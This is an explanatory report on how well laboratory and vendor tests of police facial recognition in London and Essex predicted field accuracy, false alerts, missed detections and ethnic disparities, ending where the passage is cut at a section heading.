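# How well pre-deployment testing predicted the real-world behaviour of police AI systems

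## How police AI is tested and what its accuracy figures mean

Police forces use artificial intelligence to compare faces in a crowd with pictures of wanted people, detect gunshots in street noise, forecast where crime will happen or who will offend, look for weapons and, more recently, draft reports. A force considering buying such a system often has an accuracy figure, such as "97% accurate", from pre-deployment testing. Pre-deployment testing here means any measurement that the vendor, a laboratory or the buyer makes before officers use the system on real cases. The force needs to know how the system will behave on its own streets. The best evidence is a field evaluation, which measures the system in its real setting against true answers that are either already known or established afterwards. Both kinds of measurement now exist for several police systems, so we can compare them.

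Face recognition has the most settled vocabulary for testing police AI. The software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of face images police have loaded for the day, and immediately alerts officers to a possible match. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches a database of known faces after an event, using a stored image of an unknown person. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live recognition in March 2026, with a national rollout planned. Live cameras there scanned 4.6 million faces during 2024. At that volume, one false alert per thousand faces would mean about 4,600 false alerts a year.

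### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) is the international standard for testing biometric systems, which recognise people by their physical features or behaviour. It distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations.

A technology evaluation runs one or more algorithms on a stored collection of images. The testers know who is in every picture, and they score the system's output against these correct answers, called the ground truth. Because the collection stays fixed, they can repeat the test exactly or run it on a rival product. The US government's benchmark of face recognition algorithms is one example. Its results depend on the people and conditions in the collection. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for US legislators, points out that most of the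 benchmark's search images are much higher quality than the surveillance stills police commonly have. On images of roughly webcam quality, the best algorithm made seven times as many errors as on good ones.

A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including its cameras, on volunteers in a staged setting that imitates the intended use. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), an example from outside policing, covered the user interface, identity document checks and the detection of spoofed faces as well as face matching. The testers know who the volunteers are, so the ground truth is again fairly reliable, but they can repeat the result only as far as they can control the staging.

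An operational evaluation measures the system where police use it, on whoever happens to be there. The Policing Project compares the sequence of tests to the development of a racing car, where engineers test the engine, a driver takes the car round a test track, and then it races. It argues that only operational testing can establish real-world accuracy, because only operational testing includes the images officers actually search and the officers who review the results.

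Operational tests are the closest to real use on the street, but they are also the tests in which the right answers are hardest to establish. If a wanted man walks past a camera without setting off an alert, the miss goes unrecorded. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, the only way to measure how many people the cameras miss is to "seed" the crowd by putting known officers or staff on a special watchlist and sending them through. The classification of false alerts can also be uncertain, because the definitions in the College's *Terminology* (2022) allow an operator to class an alert as false by comparing the two pictures, without anyone speaking to the person. Operational tests have also been uncommon. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2007) classed the large majority of biometric tests as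 technology or scenario evaluations.

Some tests do not fit neatly into one class. The *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, published in March 2026 by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a live system that some police forces use. The laboratory classes the test as a technology evaluation because the software ran on stored video. But the video came from five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, during which 401 actors, extras and police cadets each walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd. These conditions were much closer to real use than a set of portraits would be, though still easier in some ways. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached, and the laboratory matched them against photographs taken the same day. ISO/IEC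 warns that matching generally gets harder as the time between the two pictures grows, and wants testers to use a gap like the one in real use. Custody photographs on a real watchlist can be years old, so the laboratory's detection rate is probably somewhat higher than police would get with such photographs, though the test cannot show by how much.

### Thresholds, missed people and false alerts

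Two pictures of the same person never score as identical, and pictures of different people sometimes score high. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the similarity score above which the system raises an alert or returns a candidate. Each product has its own scale, so thresholds from different products can't be compared directly. The laboratory used 55 for its main Corsight results, while POST gives 0.6 as the setting in some other British police systems.

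Two measures depend on the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of people on the list whom the system correctly identifies. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not on the list whom the system wrongly matches to someone on it. The College of Policing instead divides false alerts by everybody who passes, which makes almost no difference when hardly any of them are on the list. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. When the National Physical Laboratory raised it from 45 to 63, the TPIR fell from 93.8% to 83.1%, and the number of false alerts in the test fell from 48 to none. A vendor can quote a high TPIR by choosing a low threshold, so the College advises forces and vendors against concentrating on that rate.

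The FPIR also depends on the length of the watchlist, since each added face is another chance of an accidental resemblance. The laboratory tested against about 180,000 custody images, far more than police load in practice, and observed an FPIR of 0.17% at a threshold of 55. Scaling that rate in proportion to watchlist size, it estimated an FPIR of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. This is a reasonable approximation for many systems, though ISO/IEC notes that the FPIR of some search methods does not scale this way.

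Buyers should read "1 in 57,000" with some care, because it rests on seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, and three of the volunteers set off all seven. ISO/IEC's rule of thumb is that a tester needs at least 11 errors to be 90% confident of being within 50% of the true rate, and 30 errors to be within 30%. Both rules assume independent trials, and ten walks by one person are not independent. The laboratory's standard error on the 0.17% estimate is 0.13 percentage points. The true rate is low, but it could well be double the estimate or half of it.

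### How a low error rate can still give mostly false alerts

An officer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. Neither the TPIR nor the FPIR gives this. The measure that does is precision, the share of a system's alerts that turn out to be correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines. With *b* for the base rate:

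precision = (*b* × TPIR) ÷ (*b* × TPIR + (1 − *b*) × FPIR)

Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. With a TPIR of 89%, the system correctly flags about 18 of the 20. If the FPIR is 1 in 1,000, the other 99,980 people set off about 100 false alerts, and precision is 18 in 118, or about 15%. The College of Policing suggests 1 in 1,000 as the upper limit for most deployments, so a system could just meet the guidance even though more than five in six of its alerts were false. If the FPIR is 1 in 57,000, the same crowd sets off fewer than two false alerts and precision is about 91%.

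The detection rate and the crowd are the same in both cases, but changing the crowd matters just as much. If only two of the 100,000 people were on the list, the system with an FPIR of 1 in 57,000 would raise about as many false alerts as true ones, even though its error rates had not changed. Doctors face the same problem when screening for rare diseases, and Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police in Wales encountered it when they scanned the crowds at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff.

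The table below applies the National Physical Laboratory's rates for an 18,000-image watchlist to the same 100,000 people, 20 of them on the list.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 19 | 120 | 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18 | 53 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17 | 5 | 78% |

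Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 means missing one or two more of the 20 wanted people, but it spares about 115 others a false alert. Most forces would presumably accept that, although a miss matters more if the person is about to hurt someone. The table also shows that, at a threshold of 55, lengthening the list from 1,800 images to 18,000 lowers precision from about 91% to about 50%. The drop might be smaller in practice, because a longer list would probably include more of the people walking by.

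A police force needs to know which measure "97% accurate" refers to. If the system is right about 97% of people on the watchlist and 97% of everyone else, then in a crowd of about 100,000 that includes 20 people on the watchlist, it would find 19 of the 20 and raise about 3,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. If 97% is only the true-positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of people on the watchlist that the system finds, the force still doesn't know how many false alerts to expect. If 97% is the precision from an earlier deployment, the share of alerts that were correct, it applies only to places where a similar proportion of people are on the watchlist.

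The figure might also be the share of all decisions that were correct. This is the ordinary meaning of accuracy, but it is the least useful one here, because a system that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.98% of this crowd. *Facial recognition* (2026), a blog post about cameras in shops, makes the same calculation using a figure of one shoplifter per 10,000 visits. StatsChat's *Facial recognition* (2019) objects on these grounds to a police error rate of 1 in 1,000. The police had divided their mistakes by all the faces scanned, and by that measure the error rate would have been even lower with the software switched off. ISO/IEC discourages summarising performance in a single number unless the method accounts for factors such as how serious each kind of error is.

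Some retrospective search systems have no threshold and always return a fixed number of the most similar faces. ISO/IEC regards the FPIR as meaningless for these systems, since every search returns somebody. The important questions are whether the right face is on the list and what the officer does with the others. Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, also worry that tests always include the correct person in the database. In a real search the suspect may not be in it, and then every face the officer sees belongs to the wrong person.

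The same terms apply to other police systems. For a gunshot detector, the base rate is the share of loud bangs that are gunfire, and the ground truth may have to come from spent casings or witnesses. A crime forecast has to be checked against recorded crime, which is only part of the crime that happens.

### What it means for a test to predict the field

Saying that a test "predicted the field" can mean that the system had the same error rate in use, that competing systems ranked in the same order, that the differences between groups of people were the same, or that the system affected people as the test gave reason to expect. A system can meet one of these standards but not another, and the cases that follow have to meet all four.

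In the most literal sense, a test predicts field performance if the error rate is the same in both, and this is the easiest standard to fail. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) tested two well-known recognition systems on the kind of picture an investigator might have, with low resolution or part of the face hidden. Accuracy fell to as low as 65%, from above 95% in earlier work. This was also a laboratory test, largely with synthetic faces, and the systems are now some years old, so the size of the drop matters less than its cause. Some variation is normal even when nothing has gone wrong. In the Corsight test, the TPIR at a fixed threshold ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. A field result is therefore a serious failure of prediction if it differs from the laboratory figure by a factor of ten,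 but not if it differs by a few points.

Technology evaluations are more reliable for ranking algorithms than for predicting their error rates in use. ISO/IEC lists the comparison of algorithms as their typical result, and advises testers to choose material that is neither too hard nor too easy for the algorithms. Such material helps separate good products from bad ones, but it does not reproduce the conditions on a particular street. A test may still help a buyer choose between two products even if its error rates are wrong for both, provided that poor images or a bad camera angle do not affect one much more than the other.

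An overall accuracy figure can hide differences between groups. Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement*, makes the general argument that two groups can have the same overall accuracy while one of them has far more of the false matches. Whether a test finds such differences can also depend on the system's settings. The National Physical Laboratory found statistically significant differences in false alerts at a threshold of 50 or below, with the highest rate among Black women. It found none at 55, but only three people in the test had any false alerts at that setting, too few to reveal a difference. A finding of equal treatment therefore holds, at most, for the threshold and watchlist size that the testers had in mind, and a force that lowers the threshold to catch more people can no longer rely on it.

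The consequences of a false alert are the furthest removed from anything a vendor measures. A false alert may end when an operator glances at two pictures and dismisses it, or it may lead to a stop or an arrest, but the false positive identification rate is the same either way. The outcome depends largely on the human check. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 801 volunteers judged pairs of faces that included false matches by four commercial algorithms of comparable accuracy. The volunteers caught some of the mistakes, but fewer of those that had passed a stricter threshold, presumably because strangers who score that high really do look alike. So a force that raises its threshold will get fewer false alerts, but its officers will find the remaining ones harder to recognise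 as false. How well the volunteers did also depended on which algorithm had made the mistakes, so two products with the same error rates on paper could lead to different numbers of wrongful stops. The volunteers were untrained members of the public who had no time limit and did not know the algorithm's result, whereas a police officer in the street has less time and knows that the system has reported a match.

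## Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019 and began using it operationally in 2020. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) is a critical account of that history by a Green Party member of the London Assembly. An independent field study, a laboratory test and several years of heavy use give very different impressions of how often the force's software is wrong.

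### The trials of 2016 to 2019

Fussey and Murray, researchers at the University of Essex, observed the last six trials for *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They attended the briefings before each trial, sat in the control rooms while officers decided which alerts to act on, and attended the debriefings afterwards.

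The system produced 46 matches, 42 of which were suitable for analysis. Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16 matches. They tried to stop someone on the other 26 occasions but lost four people in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had been wrong 14 times and right eight. Fussey and Murray reported that 8 of the 42 matches, or 19%, were verifiably correct.

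The police put their error rate at about 1 in 1,000. Both figures can be true, because the researchers measured precision, which divides by the number of alerts, while the police measured something close to the FPIR, which divides by the number of faces scanned. Suppose 30,000 people walk past the cameras and 11 of them are on the watchlist. An FPIR of 1 in 1,000 gives 30 false alerts. If the system finds eight of the 11, 8 of its 38 alerts are correct, or 21%. The crowd in this example is invented, but its detection rate is close to the 72% that Mansfield (2023) gives for the software of that period in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, and the number of alerts is close to what the researchers saw.

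The 19% figure is a minimum because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whom officers rejected or the four who got away, and a few of those matches may have been right. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers were a weak check on the system, catching 16 of at least 30 mistakes and stopping people because of 14 others. Fussey and Murray saw officers judge matches inconsistently and described a presumption in favour of intervening.

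Some alerts that a test of face matching would count as successes relied on outdated watchlist information. The force had to assemble each watchlist by hand from several databases, and the system occasionally flagged a person for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested the person for something less serious, which would probably not have justified a place on the watchlist.

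The trials also did little to examine whether the cameras helped policing. Fussey and Murray found that the force had concentrated on technical performance and had no clear research plan for assessing the cameras' usefulness. Because the trials were also live police operations, the aims of research and policing could conflict. For example, a person who avoids the cameras is declining to take part in the research, but an officer may treat this as suspicious.

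### The National Physical Laboratory's test

In 2021 the force won Home Office money to have its software tested, and it joined South Wales Police in hiring the National Physical Laboratory to do the work. The laboratory tested version 4 of NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. Both forces were already using this version, so the test came after the first use on real cases but before the later growth in scanning.

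In this test, volunteers walked through the crowd at five police deployments in the summer of 2022, and the laboratory later reused the footage for Corsight. The 405 volunteers were aged 12 to 76, and nearly all described themselves as Asian, Black or White. About 132,000 other people walked past during those five days. Staff photographed each volunteer in the style of a custody picture. They scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after every walk, and so logged about 4,000 walks. The volunteers were not on the watchlist police were using that day, so they set off no alerts for the officers on duty.

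The laboratory saved the video and ran it through NeoFace later. It first used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images of other people, which the report calls filler images. The laboratory had checked for volunteers who might also have a custody record and removed four people from the filler set, so any match between a volunteer and a filler image was wrong. The FPIR was the share of walks that produced such a match. The testers ignored matches involving passers-by because they could not tell which were correct. They then added the volunteers' own photographs to the watchlist, ran the video again and compared the alerts with the barcode log to calculate the TPIR.

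The table gives Mansfield's results at five thresholds. The last two columns scale the FPIR to a watchlist of 18,000 images, about the size the force used in 2026, and apply it to 4.65 million faces, roughly the number its cameras scanned that year up to mid-October.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR with 178,000 images | FPIR scaled to 18,000 images | Expected false alerts in 4.65 million faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
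| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 860 | 5,400 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 2,100 | 2,300 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | 240 |
| 0.64 | 79% | none observed | at most 1 in 13,000 | at most 350 |

The last row gives an upper limit. When a test finds no errors in 4,000 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 4,000, at 95% confidence. This limit is higher than the estimate for a threshold of 0.62 only because it allows for errors that the test missed by chance. Raising the threshold cannot create false alerts, so a reasonable forecast for 0.64 would have been below the 240 estimated for 0.62. That estimate is itself uncertain because it rests on two false matches, both involving the same volunteer.

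The laboratory's headline TPIR at the default threshold of 0.60 was 89%, not the 85% in the table. The testers got the higher figure by relaxing the settings that determine which faces in the London video are good enough to compare. They chose the new settings after a first run on the same footage, so 89% is probably slightly too high as a forecast for new footage. The change also raised the FPIR from 0.25% to 0.30%, because some of the extra faces were poor quality.

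Differences between groups appeared mainly at the lower thresholds. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one false match. Of these, 22 were Black and three were White, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. This difference was statistically significant. At 0.60, with the relaxed settings, only seven people had a false match. None was White, but the laboratory did not find the imbalance significant. At 0.64 there were no false matches, and the laboratory recorded the same false positive identification rate for every group. It advised police to use 0.60 or above where they could.

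At a threshold of 0.60, the system also recognised Black women less often than everyone else, on 83% of walks past the camera compared with 90%. The difference was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level, but the p-value was 0.051, so the result is weak evidence that the system treats the two groups alike.

### False alerts in use

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment of the year up to 16 October, all with a minimum threshold of 0.64. Its rows add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and about 2,880 alerts, of which 17 were false. That is about one false alert per 270,000 faces, and about 0.6% of alerts.

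The laboratory's results implied fewer than about 240 false alerts, and the force recorded 17. The test correctly indicated that false alerts would be rare at this threshold, but it was too small to show how rare. Several things could have made the recorded number lower than the forecast. Many passers-by look down at their phones, which the volunteers were not supposed to do. The filler images contained equal numbers of men and women from each ethnic group, unlike a real watchlist. NEC may also have improved the software since 2022, and the deployment record doesn't give the version the force was using. None of these explanations counts against the test, since an error in this direction means fewer wrongful stops than a buyer would have planned for.

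The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The false alert rate over that year was 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. South East Londoner calculated from the deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

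From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people. At the 2026 rate for London as a whole, a crowd of that size would produce one or two false alerts, so Croydon's result is good but typical. The force also says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes in Croydon.

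Police elsewhere have had comparable results. A trial in Western Australia produced nine wrong alerts in 1.38 million faces, or about 1 in 150,000.

I think the London evidence is a real success for testing, at least on false alerts.

The laboratory used the force's own cameras, software and streets, with a real crowd. It changed little beyond using a different watchlist and adding some people whose identities it knew, so few differences between test and use could make the forecast wrong. The forecast's success applies only to one version of the software at one threshold. The same supplier's earlier software had an FPIR of about 1 in 1,000 with a watchlist of only 2,000 to 4,000 images, so neither the 19% from the trials nor the recent record is a good guide to how a different version or a lower threshold would perform.

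### Who the false alerts fell on

Eight of the ten people listed as wrongly flagged in the 2024–25 annual report were Black. According to the BBC, the force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what proportion of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were Black and each alert was independent, eight or more of the ten false alerts would fall on Black people about one time in 18. If a quarter were Black, this would happen about one time in 2,400. The force's conclusion could therefore hold only if the crowd was close to half Black or the force used a different method of comparison.

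False alerts can be unevenly spread across groups because the software may be worse at distinguishing faces within some groups, or because the watchlist may contain more faces from one group, which gives passers-by from that group more chances of an accidental match. Mansfield estimated the combined effect for a watchlist of 10,000 that reflected London arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for White men and women. Mansfield warned that at settings that allow more false alerts, these alerts are "likely to occur disproportionately within Black and Asian ethnicities".

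The test correctly indicated the direction of the imbalance, but its formal finding of equal treatment at a threshold of 0.64 was much weaker than it sounded, because 4,000 walks produced no false matches to compare between groups. In deployment, scanning three million faces produced ten false alerts, enough to make an imbalance visible. Few people were affected, and the laboratory's criteria would allow a system to count as equitable if the difference had virtually no effect on outcomes. Whether ten wrongful alerts a year meet that standard is partly a question of values, and it will be harder to argue that they do as the force scans more people.

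### Missed people

The deployment record does not include people on the watchlist who passed the cameras without setting off an alert. The best available estimate of how many the system detects is still the laboratory's true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 79% at a threshold of 0.64. If the system did equally well in 2026, its roughly 2,860 correct alerts would imply about 750 misses. The real number could be higher, since police custody pictures are often older than the ones in the test.

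Most of the misses in the test seem to have happened because it was hard to capture a usable face in a moving crowd. When the laboratory searched the same database with about 4,000 still photographs of the volunteers, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time, and nearly all the correct matches scored above 0.65. In the street, people block the camera's view of one another. On the most crowded day in Oxford Street, at a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller ones on 91%. A force could therefore have very few false alerts while regularly missing short people in busy places, and its published figures would not show the misses.

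In a trial on London's railways, British Transport Police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The low false-alert rate does not show how well the system detected people on the watchlist. Few of them may have passed the cameras, or the cameras may have missed them. Sending known volunteers past the cameras, as the College of Policing recommends, would help to distinguish between the two.

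### What officers count as a false alert

Fussey and Murray could watch officers handle each match, but the force compiled the 2026 totals itself. Its record lists about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because nobody established the person's identity. The figures in a few rows do not add up, which leaves another dozen or so alerts unclassified. If all the unconfirmed and unclassified alerts were false, the number of false alerts would rise from 17 to about 80, or roughly 1 in 60,000 faces. That would be much worse than the published figure, but still within what the force expected from the laboratory test. These alerts therefore could not overturn the result on false alerts unless officers also mislabelled many of the alerts they marked as confirmed.

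A true alert means only that the person on camera is the person on the watchlist, so "99.4% correct" is not the share of alerts that caught an offender. In 2026 about 1,500 alerts led to an arrest, about 330 to some other outcome and about 1,050 to no action. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged in the previous year's report were not wanted for arrest. This is partly because the force also uses the cameras to find people under court restrictions and check that they are complying. An officer may stop such a person, find nothing wrong and let them go, and the alert still counts as correct.

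The false-alert count also doesn't measure how seriously each mistake affected the person involved. The force says the one person officers stopped by mistake in Croydon had a brief conversation and went on their way. When the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to someone on the watchlist, officers held him for about 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, South East Londoner reported. The force's statement that no false alert has ever led to an arrest is consistent with Thompson's case, but it leaves out that the officers kept trusting the match after he had given them good evidence against it. No test of the software could have predicted that the officers would do this.

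Thompson brought a legal challenge. The Metropolitan Police later announced, in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, that a court had found the force's policy compatible with human rights law and its safeguards clear and effective. The court ruled on the policy, and an individual officer can still be too ready to believe an alert even when the policy is lawful.

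## Live facial recognition in Essex: two tests of one system

Essex Police began regular use of live facial recognition in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Two independent tests have since measured the share of people on a watchlist that the software identifies at the force's threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory ran the software on recorded video from London and Cardiff and got 89%. University of Cambridge researchers sent actors past the force's own cameras and got 50.7%. The Cambridge experiment directly measured the share of people on a watchlist who are missed, which a force's deployment records don't show.

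### What the force relied on at the start

British police had no nationally approved test to consult when Essex chose its supplier, so the force asked Corsight for evidence. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's record of how it considered discrimination, describes what the company sent. Stephen Jennings is the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments.

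Corsight supplied two sets of American results from 2022. One came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US government's benchmark. In these results, the software wrongly matched pictures of two different people at a rate of 1 in 1,000 for White men, 1 in 2,000 for White women and about 1 in 900 for Black women. Corsight described this as the smallest spread of any algorithm tested. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026), NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures that Corsight cited.

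Even if the NIST figures were right, they described the software at a setting no police force would use. At a rate of one false match per 1,000 pairs of pictures, most of the crowd in Essex would set off a false alert, because the software compares each passer-by with about 2,000 pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's later results imply about one false match per 100 million pairs at a threshold of 55. The laboratory also found a much larger difference between groups than NIST did. At a threshold of 40, 7.0% of walks by Black volunteers produced a false alert, against 0.3% for White volunteers, a ratio of more than 20. The largest ratio in the NIST figures was about two. The two tests may have used different releases of the software, but a buyer who took the NIST figures as evidence of equal treatment would have been badly misled.

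The other results came from a US Department of Homeland Security trial of face recognition in busy conditions. Corsight's software identified 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin tone group. Jennings calls this a "matching" rate, so it presumably excludes people whose faces the cameras failed to capture.

In its early paperwork, the force also used a figure from a test of a different product. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a complaint by Big Brother Watch that Essex had promised to set a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that the system would treat groups equally. That number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace, which scores faces on its own scale.

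In July 2024, police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past the cameras in a two-day acceptance test. They set off no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and the force chose 55 to be more cautious. Big Brother Watch's later accusation that Essex deployed a system it "had not even tested" is too strong. But the laboratory's results imply only one false alert in about 8,300 walks at a threshold of 45 with a watchlist of 1,800, so the officers could easily have set off none in two days.

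### The Cambridge experiment

*Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge, combines three studies that examined how accurate the system was, who appeared on watchlists and whether deployments affected crime. Essex Police lists a version dated 12 March 2026.

In the accuracy study, 188 paid actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford in February 2025. The researchers knew which of the people walking past were on the watchlist, so they could count misses as well as alerts. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people it should have found. It found men more often than women, and Jennings reports that it found Black participants more often than White ones by about ten percentage points. Sampling error cannot explain why the result was nearly 39 points below 89%. Even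 if only half of the actors were on the watchlist, chance would move the result by only about ten points either way.

False alerts were extremely rare, as in the laboratory's test. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system misidentified six people, four of them Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. The study called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black about one time in 27. This suggests a disparity in the same direction as the laboratory's results at low thresholds, but six errors are very few. Jennings's summary reports no disparity in incorrect identifications, but it covers only a threshold of 55. The two accounts would be consistent if some of the six errors occurred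 at lower thresholds.

Big Brother Watch says the study of crime found no noticeable effect during or after deployments. This is only weak evidence that the cameras do not deter crime, because a van that visits a town for a few hours would have to change behaviour a great deal to have a noticeable effect on recorded crime. But without evidence of deterrence, the case for the vans in Essex depends on the people they find, which makes the detection rate more important.

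### Why the detection rates differ so much

| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from | Five summer days in 2022, London and Cardiff | February 2025, Chelmsford |
| Cameras | Those of earlier police deployments elsewhere | Essex Police vans |
| Volunteers | 401 | 188 |
| TPIR at a threshold of 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Black–White difference in TPIR | 3 points, not significant | About 10 points, significant |

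The reasons for the gap can only be inferred, but the laboratory's figures make some explanations unlikely. The mix of volunteers cannot be the main reason, because even White men, the group with the lowest TPIR in the laboratory's test, reached 86%. A small difference in settings cannot be the main reason either, because the TPIR was still 83% at a threshold of 63. Place and date had a statistically significant effect, slightly larger than that of demographic group, but even on the worst day the TPIR was 84%, far higher than in Chelmsford. Something that varied little or not at all in the laboratory's video probably lowered the rate in Chelmsford.

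The cameras are the most likely explanation. The laboratory ran Corsight's matching software on pictures taken by another force's equipment, so it did not test the height, angle, lens or focus of the cameras on an Essex van. In the earlier NeoFace test, nearly all the difficulty was in getting a usable picture of a face in a moving crowd, and the same could easily be true here.

The weather may have made this worse. All five days in the laboratory's video were bright and sunny. February in Chelmsford is usually darker, and more people wear hoods and scarves. The Cambridge team examined whether covered faces contributed to the differences between groups. The laboratory's watchlist pictures were also taken the same day, face-on and in even light. If the Cambridge pictures were older or poorer, that would have lowered the TPIR too.

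Two other differences may have contributed. The vans had to work in real time, whereas a replay can process the video more slowly. Corsight could also have changed the software between the tests, since Jennings's timeline puts the laboratory's test in May 2025, three months after the actors walked through Chelmsford.

A small exercise by the force gives a third, much weaker indication. On 19 October 2024 its cameras in Southend scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and raised five alerts, one of them false. Officers later replayed the footage at a threshold of 40 and got alerts for four more people, who looked like people on the watchlist. The force concluded that the live system had missed them. If so, it had found four wanted people and missed four, which is close to the Cambridge rate. But if the crowd resembled the laboratory's volunteers, the laboratory's results imply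 about eight false alerts at that threshold in a crowd of this size, so all four extra alerts could have been wrong.

The Cambridge figure deserves more weight when a force is deciding what to expect on its own streets, because it came from the force's cameras, but it covers only one place in one month. The 89% is better read as what the software can do with good pictures. *Live Facial Recognition*, Essex Police's public summary of the two studies, says that both showed a high level of performance and does not mention the 50.7%.

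### One ethnic difference and two verdicts

Both tests found that the software recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than White people. The Cambridge study called the difference statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. The laboratory did not call its difference significant, but the two results are closer than that disagreement suggests.

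In the laboratory's test, the true positive identification rate at a threshold of 55 was 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for White volunteers, a gap of 3.2 points. Each rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly lie between about −1 and +7. Because that range includes zero, the test could not establish whether the rates really differed. At a threshold of 40, the rates were 97.4% and 94.2%, again 3.2 points apart, but the ethnic variation was statistically significant (p = 0.043) because individual volunteers' rates varied less.

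This kind of gap also tends to widen when recognition is harder, because if a system recognises nearly everyone, one group cannot be far ahead of another. The laboratory's two recognition rates correspond to odds of about 9.9 to 1 and 7.1 to 1, a ratio of 1.4. In a system that recognises about half of the people it should, the same ratio gives rates of roughly 54% and 46%, a gap of eight percentage points. Cambridge found a gap of about ten points. The two tests may therefore have measured much the same advantage, which the harder conditions in Chelmsford made easier to see.

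The choice of statistical test also mattered. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and got p = 0.15. The widest gap, between Black men at 94.3% and White men at 86.5%, is about three standard errors. Picking the widest of 15 possible pairs exaggerates its importance, but the gap would still be statistically significant after the standard correction. A better reason for caution is that more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the highest TPIR. The laboratory says this contributed to the demographic differences, so some of the gap may come from the location.

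This kind of bias affects people on the watchlist, because a White suspect is more likely than a Black suspect to walk past undetected. It does not make an innocent Black passer-by more likely to set off a false alert. Bland told Wilding and Booth that the difference warranted further investigation.

The force compared what happened after alerts in its past deployments and found no disparity between groups. That comparison could not have detected the problem Cambridge reported, because people the cameras miss do not appear in alert records. Essex also does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot check whether each group's share of alerts matches its share of the list.

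### The pause and the choice of threshold

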